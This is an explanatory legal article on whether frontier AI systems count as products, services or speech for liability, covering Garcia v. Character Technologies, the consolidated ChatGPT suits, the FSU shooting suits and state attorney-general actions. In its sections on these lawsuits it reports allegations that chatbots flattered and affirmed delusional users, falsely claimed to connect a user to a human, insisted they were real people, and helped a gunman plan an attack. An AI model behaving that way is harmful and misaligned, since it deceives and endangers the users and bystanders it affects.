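# Liability for AI products: frontier AI developers as product vendors or national-security actors

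## What the classification decides

Liability law for AI products determines who pays when an AI system injures a person, damages property or causes a financial loss. The main companies involved are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. What a developer owes depends partly on whether a court classifies its system as a product, like a car; a service, like an accountant's advice; or speech, like a book. Governments complicate matters further because they buy these systems for defense and sometimes treat them as national-security assets. American courts are still working out how to classify AI. In April 2026 the law firm Epstein Becker Green advised that it was safest, for now, to regard AI as both a product and a service.

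Most American product liability law is state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes that manufacturers have long wanted one federal law to replace the fifty state versions, but that Congress has legislated only for particular products and industries. Courts in different states may therefore classify the same developer differently, even when it offers one model nationwide.

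### Tort, contract and regulation

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. Judges built most of this law case by case, according to *Introduction to Tort Law*, a chapter in a University of Iowa textbook. The victim or the victim's family brings the suit, whereas the state prosecutes a crime. Damages compensate for the injury, including medical bills, lost wages, and pain. Courts add punitive damages only for malicious or outrageous conduct. Tort duties do not depend on any agreement, so a pedestrian can sue the maker of the car that hit her.

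Contract law starts from what the seller promised. The same textbook's chapter on *Products Liability* explains that a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, even without using the word "guarantee". Courts also read implied warranties into a sale, chiefly that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Warranty claims fail easily. The buyer must prove a sale of goods, because the warranty rules do not cover services. She must complain within a reasonable time and sue within four years of delivery, even if the defect appears later. The seller can also remove the implied warranties with a disclaimer as short as "as is".

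Regulation mostly operates before anyone is hurt. A public agency sets safety standards, and a company that fails to meet them may not sell its product. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sharkey (2024) uses prescription drugs to show how regulation and tort law work together. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, but some hazards appear only once a larger and more varied population takes it. Lawsuits then reveal those hazards and give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI, and argues that lawsuits matter most while regulators know too little to write good standards.

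### Fault and defect

A defendant is liable for negligence if it harms someone by failing to take the reasonable care it owed them. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so a bottler that carefully inspects every bottle is still liable when one explodes and injures a customer.

Product liability, the rules that make sellers and makers answer for injuries from defective products, draws on both. In the nineteenth century a person could usually sue only the party she had a contract with, so a driver with a defective car had no claim against the factory. As Sharkey recounts, the New York decision in *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that limit for negligence early in the twentieth century, in response to the automobile. Mass production then prompted the move to strict liability. Judges reasoned that a manufacturer could test its goods and spread the cost of injuries through insurance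 or a slightly higher price, while the victim had no way of finding out what had gone wrong inside the plant. In 1965 strict liability for defective products entered the Restatement of Torts, a nonbinding summary of the law that courts often follow. Someone harmed by an AI model has at least as much trouble finding out what went wrong in its training as those victims did with a factory.

Courts sort defects into three kinds, and the Congressional Research Service illustrates each with a case. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, as when the child guard fell out of one cigarette lighter and a child was burned. A design defect is a flaw in the design, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. In the example, a worker whose hand was caught in a die-changing machine argued that it should have come with a barrier guard. Failure to warn covers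 missing or inadequate warnings and instructions. The example is a fatal house fire in which a smoke detector did not work properly, allegedly because it hung where smoke does not easily reach. The manufacturer had mentioned this danger in the small print of a seven-page pamphlet. In all three cases, the court held only that a jury could hear the claim.

Manufacturing defects are the easiest to prove but probably the least useful against an AI developer, since one copy of a model is normally identical to the next. For the other two kinds of defect, in design and in warnings, most American courts now apply tests much like negligence. Classifying AI as a product rather than a service therefore matters less than one might expect from the phrase "strict liability", though the jury still looks at the thing sold in a product claim and at the suppliers' conduct in a service claim.

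### Products, services and ideas

The third edition of the Restatement, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, qualify when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible personal property. Sanchez (2026) reads this as widening the second edition's definition to include intangibles. The definition excludes services, and Bexis (2023), on the Drug and Device Law blog, quotes the commentary as saying that courts have been unanimous on that point.

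Courts first excluded services from strict liability to protect professionals. Judges did not want to impose it on doctors, architects or accountants, who exercise judgment for one client at a time and cannot guarantee a result. The economic argument for strict liability is also weaker where nothing is mass-produced. Sharkey notes that an Ohio court refused to call a one-of-a-kind swimming pool a product because the builder had no mass market over which to spread the cost of an accident. A California court described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits that description badly because no person acts when it answers. The same court described a product as a physical article from a manufacturing process, which fits a chatbot no better.

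Courts have also kept ideas outside product liability, but for a different reason. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (9th Cir. 1991), two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court accepted that the book's paper and print might be a product but held that its ideas and expression were not, because liability without fault would deter people from sharing what they believe they know. The plaintiffs pointed out that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, though a chart is also information on paper. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. It added in passing that software that fails to yield its intended result might also be a product.

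*Winter* also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. The label "ideas" can therefore protect a defendant more than "service", since a careless provider of services remains liable. That part of the ruling may help an AI developer less, because a developer builds the system that composes the answer, whereas Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia and bought finished copies from a British publisher.

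Software has features of all three categories, and lawyers argued about how to classify it long before chatbots. *Software Product Liability* (1990) called the choice between "good" and "service" a threshold issue, because both the sales-law warranties and strict liability could depend on it. Courts often tried to separate the disk from the program on it. Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, criticized that line as artificial, like the one courts had drawn between a cookbook and its recipes. The distinction is of little use now that most software is delivered without a disk. The third Restatement suggested treating mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service.

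In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that an algorithm was not a product. New Jersey judges used the algorithm, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment, to estimate whether a defendant would flee or endanger the public if released before trial. A mother sued the foundation responsible for the formula after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The court reasoned first that the foundation had not distributed the formula commercially, and second that the formula was neither tangible nor similar to anything tangible. *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020), a notice from the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, presents this as a ruling about software. The case is weak precedent for that because the opinion is non-binding, the plaintiff did not contest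 the first ground, and she barely engaged with the definition of a product.

Developers have used the uncertainty to argue against liability. In a 2025 filing that George Mason University (2026) reproduces, the company behind the companion app Character.AI argued that product liability law does not apply to a service like its app or to "intangible content and ideas". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida nonetheless let a design claim proceed, so far as it concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the European Union has settled the question with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026.

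### How a frontier model reaches people

The same model can look more or less like a product depending on how it is delivered. Most people use it through a consumer app. The developer runs the model on its own computers and has a direct contract with the user through the terms of use. Because the user never holds a copy and the developer can change the system quickly, the arrangement resembles a service. Sharkey puts more weight on scale, and compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to off-the-shelf goods because every user starts from the same underlying code. The app's uses are also hard to confine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) points out that the public may turn to a general chatbot for health purposes even if nobody promotes it for them.

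A second route is the application programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its output. A bank or a hospital can build its own assistant this way, and the person who uses it may have no contract with the developer and may not know which model is behind it. The closest precedents concern component parts. Sharkey argues that a developer may be liable for a defective component even if it disclaims responsibility for what others build. She relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added. The analogy is reasonable, but that was a maritime case about equipment that needed the added part to work, and many things a business attaches to a model are optional. Customization may also change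 the classification. Sharkey thinks an AI agent trained on one law firm's past work to imitate its style may be closer to a service.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a computer needs to run it. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In one respect, this is the most product-like way to release a model, because the model permanently leaves the developer's control. But weights are often free, and a developer might rely on the first ground of *Rodgers* to argue that it never distributed them commercially. That argument would be less convincing from a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers than from a charitable foundation. Later changes by strangers raise the *DeVries* problem again. Sharkey gives the example of an image generator whose maker learns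 that users are retraining it to produce sexual images of children. She suggests that the maker may then have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards.

The last route is a government contract. The buyer may be a civilian office that wants the ordinary chatbot, or a military command that wants a version built to its requirements and running on its own networks. A government agency can dictate terms that no private customer could obtain, and the people the system harms may be soldiers, or foreigners who never chose to use it.

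One company can supply AI through several routes at once. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to consumers and API access to businesses, won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and released the weights of two models that August. A court that found OpenAI to be a product manufacturer would still need to know which system caused the harm and how it reached the victim.

### Classifying the system and classifying the developer

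Asking whether the law should treat frontier developers as product vendors or as national-security actors combines two separate questions. The first is whether the developer supplies a product or a service. The second is whether the government deals with the developer as an ordinary seller or as a holder of something that bears on the country's defense. Answering one does not settle the other. A developer that delivers a targeting system to the army may be supplying a product and also be a national-security actor. If its engineers operate a model for an intelligence agency, the work looks like a service, but the developer's relation to the state is much the same. A homework app is ordinary commerce whether a court calls it a product or a service.

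The second classification can also apply at different levels, covering either a single contract or the whole company, including products that the military will never use. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration to sell shares to the public, is a commercial document. Its cover gives an industry code that the Securities and Exchange Commission labels "Services-Prepackaged Software", though the code has no force in a tort case. Yet the same filing warns investors about the company's conflict with the Pentagon, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals panel upheld that designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to review it.

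National-security status of this kind lets the government exclude a supplier, restrict what it sells or demand changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was taking its two newest models offline, and wrote that investors had to price in the government's willingness to switch off a flagship product overnight. An order to withdraw a model does not by itself excuse the developer from compensating people the model has already harmed.

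National-security status can also protect a company from liability. The government contractor defense, a US rule, can shield a supplier from state tort claims over equipment built to government specifications, even if an ordinary seller would have had to answer them. A contract that lets the military decide how the equipment must work can therefore also protect the contractor, which can respond to an injured person's suit over the design by arguing that the military made that decision.

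## The case for treating AI systems as products

A developer that sells a chatbot to the public chooses the training data, tests, safeguards and release date without specifications from a military buyer, and it keeps the revenue. People who want courts to treat AI systems as products begin their argument with this control. They include families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death, their lawyers, several state attorneys general, and scholars such as Sharkey.

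### Control, cost and scale

The families argue that a company designed the behavior that harmed their relatives. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory feature that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". One of her lawyers, Meetali Jain, founded the Tech Justice Law Project, which sues technology companies on behalf of people harmed by their products. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Jain spoke of holding the companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". On this view, a chatbot's memory and humanlike manner are design features, like the guard on a factory machine, and the company could have chosen different ones.

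Tort scholars often ask who could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. A user cannot inspect a model, and a parent may not know that a child is talking to one. The developer can test the model before release, watch for problems across millions of conversations, and change the app for everyone at once.

*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that even developers cannot explain in detail why a generative system produces one answer and not another. This complicates the case for treating AI systems as products, because a developer cannot always repair a fault the way a carmaker replaces a bad bolt. But that case rests only on how the developer compares with others who might have prevented the harm, and none of them understands the model any better.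 Some of the fixes that families want, such as age checks, do not require understanding the model.

The argument from scale has long been applied to mass-produced goods. A company with that many customers can test for rare failures and spread the cost of compensation over all of them. In a November 2025 memorandum, lawyers for seven plaintiffs suing OpenAI cited the company's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users, about 68 million of them in the United States. A design flaw that seriously harmed one in a million weekly users would harm 700 people. Sharkey's comparison of chatbots with off-the-shelf goods relies on this economic argument.

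Her other main argument, that lawsuits uncover hazards regulators have missed, also applies to these cases. A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can demand the company's internal records. The families suing OpenAI accuse it of rushing a model to market without adequate safety testing, and OpenAI has the test results and internal messages that would prove or disprove this.

A plaintiff could argue all of this in negligence without calling the AI system a product, but the label still helps. Product liability can extend to companies further up the supply chain that never dealt with the user. It also gives the plaintiff another basis for a claim if a court decides that the company owed the user no duty of care. The defendants made that no-duty argument in Garcia, the first important test of the product theory.

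### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued in October 2024, in what her lawyers describe as the country's first suit to blame an AI company for a wrongful death. In the key ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided the defendants' motions to dismiss. A motion to dismiss asks the court to end a case early because the alleged facts, even if true, give no legal claim. Conway therefore had to accept Garcia's version of events, and no court ever tested it.

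In that version, the story begins at Google, where the engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped develop a conversational model called LaMDA. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, let users chat with fictional people, celebrities and characters they invented themselves. The characters stuttered, showed the moving dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until mid-2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and up.

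Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, spent more time alone in his room, and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and took his own life.

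Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all of her claims and that the app was a service rather than a product. They also denied owing Sewell a duty of care, and Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Conway had little Florida law to work with on the product question. Florida follows the second Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but doesn't define the term. When a plaintiff asks Florida's courts to extend strict liability to something new, the courts consider the rule's purpose and what courts elsewhere have done. Conway accepted the usual rule that ideas are not products, and cited cases in which families had sued over deaths they blamed on video games or *Dungeons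 & Dragons* and lost.

Those cases left open whether the software that delivers the ideas could be a product. Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Lyft driver hit a man who sued the company, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product, because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it expressed. She also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, where the plaintiff challenged its lack of age detection and its practice of showing the nearest users first. Both are weak authority, because *Brookes* came from a trial court and the Grindr case ended before the judge adopted the recommendation.

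Conway then sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report a problem, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have hurt Sewell but "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

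The line is easy to apply to an age check, which the company could add without changing the characters' words. It is harder to apply to mannerisms, because a chatbot displays them by writing things like "uhm". Conway's reasoning about cause also favors plaintiffs. Harmful content nearly always reaches people through somebody's design choices, and publishers make such choices too. Without a further limit, a plaintiff could recast a complaint about a book's contents as a complaint about how the publisher edited it.

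Conway was more tentative about free speech. She agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state law barred from buying beer. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that what mattered was how a chatbot resembles those media. Video games, for instance, earned protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but the company could raise the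 defense again.

For frontier developers, the ruling on Google may matter as much as the one on the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Conway held that Google would not be liable just because Character Technologies used technology resembling what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google invented and first built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. Conway let the component claim proceed, along with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing. A developer that only publishes research would have a good defense to a component claim, but one that supplies its model to an app maker and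 helps fit it to the app would face a greater risk of liability.

Most of the other claims survived. Conway rejected Garcia's theory that the company owed Sewell a duty because it controlled the app, since the relevant cases involved physical custody, such as a hospital's over a patient. But she found a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed over the defendants' objection that Garcia had not shown a habit of reading warnings. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct, and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia had already said she wished to drop Alphabet.

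### What the ruling left open

Conway left it to a jury to decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether a safer version was feasible, and whether the app caused Sewell's death. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind any other court, and the Florida Supreme Court is the final authority on Florida law.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, considers Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". A higher court might have given the ruling more weight or reversed it, but a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* explains. The defendants asked Conway for permission to appeal early, and she refused in July 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, which ended the prospect of a trial or an appeal.

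Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling settles whether AI systems are products. Morrison Foerster wrote in the title of its client alert that software had gained a "new status" as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-based analysis from social media to AI systems. Epstein Becker Green still thought it prudent, almost a year after the ruling, to plan for both classifications. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might be "false hope", but he also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

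Some of the disagreement comes from the order itself. Conway explicitly postponed the speech question, but wrote that Character.AI "is a product" for the purposes of the claims about the app. This is one judge's answer for one app, though the quoted words sound like settled law when read alone. It also depends on a distinction between design and content that nobody had yet tried to apply to evidence.

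The ruling is also narrower than Garcia's own lawyers suggested. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they wrote that Conway had reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. In her order, Conway treated the app as a product and the model mainly as a possibly defective component. This distinction may not matter much for a company like OpenAI, which makes both the model and the app, but it matters a good deal for a developer whose model runs inside someone else's app.

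### The social-media cases

The distinction between design and content came to AI from litigation over social media. Thousands of families and many public bodies have sued Meta, YouTube and other companies, claiming that their platforms addict children. Courts have disagreed about whether a platform is a product.

In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (March 2023), a California trial court decided that Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, was "more akin to a service than a product". It did not consider whether the recommendation algorithm or the newsfeed might be products on their own. In November 2023, a federal court in California examined individual functions in a large group of cases about adolescent addiction. According to the National Law Review, the court asked whether each challenged function was a product and declined to classify whole platforms. It let claims proceed where the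 function was more like tangible property than like ideas or expression. Conway used the same method for Character.AI.

In California state court, by contrast, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims in *Social Media Cases* (2023) but let the families go ahead with ordinary negligence claims. The first of these cases reached a verdict in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, including in their failure to warn of the danger to young users. Because the product liability claims had been dismissed, the jury did not decide whether Instagram or YouTube is a product, and it did not apply strict liability.

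The verdict therefore does not prove that software is now a product, although some people cite it as proof. It shows that a jury can blame a company's design choices for psychological harm, even when the harm has other possible causes in the user's life. Families suing AI developers face the same argument about causes, so the verdict is useful to them, but it also suggests that they may not need the product label to win. The California courts are preparing more trials. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, the two sides were disputing in September 2026 whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

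Chatbots differ from social media in ways that both help and hurt plaintiffs. Most content on a social platform comes from other users, so a plaintiff has to separate the company's design from their posts. A chatbot's developer cannot so easily blame someone else, because its own system writes the replies. But this also makes the design harder to separate from the words. A court can consider Instagram's endless scroll apart from any particular post, while a chatbot's agreeable manner exists only in what it writes.

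### The suits against OpenAI

That difficulty is greater in the cases against OpenAI, where families apply the design theory to a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition on February 3 to coordinate twelve lawsuits from around California so that one judge can manage their shared issues. OpenAI supported the petition, but two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

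The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes the eight suits that the original petition covered. Five are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three were brought by people who say ChatGPT damaged their own mental health. In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI broke a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately encourage suicide, and that this breach is itself proof of negligence.

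According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs in these cases all allege that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is a defective product. Their memorandum alleges that ChatGPT remembered intimate personal information, imitated human empathy, pressed users to continue the conversation, and was available at any hour. It also alleges that ChatGPT was sycophantic, tending to agree with users and affirm their feelings even when they were delusional. The memorandum calls these "design-based harms", a term that fits Conway's distinction well.

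Some of the allegations fit that distinction better than others. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when it did not connect him to anyone, according to a summary of their suit by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). If that is true, the message described a safety function that the app did not have, and a court can call this a defect without judging any idea. Sycophancy is harder to classify. It looks like a property of the design because it occurs in conversations on every subject and a developer can measure and reduce it in training. But a jury could only see it by reading what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI can reply that the family is really suing over the words.

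The name of the proceeding is weak evidence that ChatGPT is legally a product. OpenAI's filings in the same cases call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review, and in *Raine* the company also relies on its terms of use. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written shortly before the hearing, stresses that the coordination process does not address the merits. The firm sees the process as a sign that plaintiffs are adopting mass-tort procedures, which are used when many people sue over one source of harm.

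Plaintiffs have also prepared for a ruling that an AI system is not a product. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a June filing in San Francisco, lists design defect and failure to warn twice, under both strict liability and negligence. It adds a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when a company takes on a task for someone's protection and performs it carelessly. If a judge ruled that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims would probably fail, but the suit could continue on the other claims.

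The killing behind First County Bank's suit has led to a second case, in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him. The bank represents Adams's estate, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's, sued OpenAI separately. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because it largely overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

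Seeborg accepted that the two suits overlapped and made the same kinds of claims, including strict liability for design and warnings. But he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A design that encourages a delusional man to hurt someone else may not encourage him to hurt himself. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these dangers, which would affect its duty to warn. The ruling concerns which courts may hear the dispute, and Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Still, his reasoning suggests that plaintiffs in a design case may have to connect each alleged defect to a particular kind of harm.

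A Florida suit raises the problem of harm to outsiders even more sharply. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, also from Law360, reports that she responded in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

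As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The parents it interviewed included Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son had died. A statute classifying AI systems as products, such as the proposed AI LEAD Act, could settle the question for later plaintiffs.

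### The state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. They allege facts similar to those in the families' suits. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

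The states rely instead on consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive or unfairly treat their customers. These laws generally cover services as well as goods, so the states can win without persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a product. They also have less to prove about any one person, because they can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public about safety and what it knew, whereas a family must show that the chatbot caused a particular death. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

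OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said teenagers use the chatbot for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". The safeguards may help OpenAI show that it acted responsibly. But the states can also cite them as evidence that such safeguards were feasible, and ask why OpenAI did not add them sooner.

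The states have reason to think the approach can work. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The settlement ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. A month earlier, Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports, a federal judge had rejected most of Meta's attempts to defeat a multistate suit without a trial. The coalition suing OpenAI is much smaller so far, with eight attorneys general compared with the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. All eight except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had filed its own suit against OpenAI in June.

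Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states' attorneys general are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would be an unusual remedy in a consumer protection case, because it concerns systems that OpenAI has not yet sold.

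## The case for treating AI systems as services or speech

OpenAI, Character Technologies and their supporters argue that a chatbot is a service, that its answers are ideas, and that the law protects this kind of speech. They ask courts to consider what the user receives. The company's computers compose an answer to each question, probably in words no other user will get. The user receives no physical object, and any harm from the answer comes from what it says. A judge could accept one of the three arguments and reject the others, and they differ in how well they protect a developer.

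### An answer made for one user

Design-defect law assumes a fixed design. A jury examines a ladder for flaws and considers whether the maker could have built a safer one. A chatbot's answer, however, depends on the question, the conversation so far and sometimes what the system has stored about the user, so the developer cannot test every answer in advance. In this respect, a chatbot's answers resemble the services of accountants, whom courts exempt from strict liability.

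Plaintiffs reply that courts should examine the software that produces the answers, rather than any individual answer. A navigation app gives drivers different routes, but the same software calculates them all. Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over her husband's death, argues that ChatGPT is a product because it is generally available to the public and because OpenAI describes it as one. The second point is weak, since banks also call their accounts products. The first is better because it draws on the economic argument for strict liability.

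### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

Developers get more help from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (9th Cir. 1991), in which the court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom guide that had misled two foragers. The foragers proposed limiting strict liability to books that teach a physical activity and that people use while doing something inherently dangerous. The court called this limit illusory because ideas are often closely tied to action and no clear line separates these books from others. A developer can make the same argument against a special rule for dangerous chatbot advice, which might also cover recipes, exercise plans and home repairs.

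The best precedents for the foragers in *Winter* were the cases on aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (9th Cir. 1981), an airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The words and figures on the pilot's chart were correct, but its two drawings of the approach appeared to use the same scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product. The *Winter* judges accepted that result because they saw charts as technical tools, like compasses.

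A chatbot can be used like a book or like an instrument. Someone who asks it for an essay on poisonous fungi is using it much as readers used Putnam's mushroom guide. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat is using it more like a compass, because the chatbot does the identifying that the guide left to its readers. A developer would answer that an identification is still an opinion in words, and that a chatbot, unlike a compass, can also do unrelated things such as write poems. A court could still use the chart cases to classify the system by the task it was doing when the harm occurred.

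### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI is making these arguments in Florida, where a gunman killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two, sued in federal court in May 2026. Other plaintiffs followed, including Elizabeth Mall in July and Reese Gourley, a survivor (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). State authorities say the gunman got advice from ChatGPT on when and where he would find the most victims on campus and which gun and ammunition to use, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. They say its responses also included a statement that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved.

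Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, as well as giving him information. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), Joshi claims that ChatGPT endorsed Ikner's view that he was sane and rational, and helped convince him that change can require violence. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting and no way of knowing the gunman's plan, Law360 reports. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits on broader grounds. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's arguments that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, and that OpenAI is not liable when a criminal uses factual information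 from a chatbot. The court does not appear to have ruled on these motions as of early December.

The argument about duty draws on a long-standing rule that people ordinarily have no legal duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or their own conduct created the danger. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found a duty under Florida law based on the defendants' own conduct in creating the danger.

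Joshi also claims negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person unfit to handle it. She alleges that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted Ikner's account and failed to do so. On this claim, it helps Joshi if ChatGPT is a continuing service, because OpenAI keeps control over access to it, whereas a carmaker cannot take back a car after selling it. Her difficulty is that a lender is normally liable only if he knew or should have known that the borrower was dangerous, and OpenAI says it could not have known.

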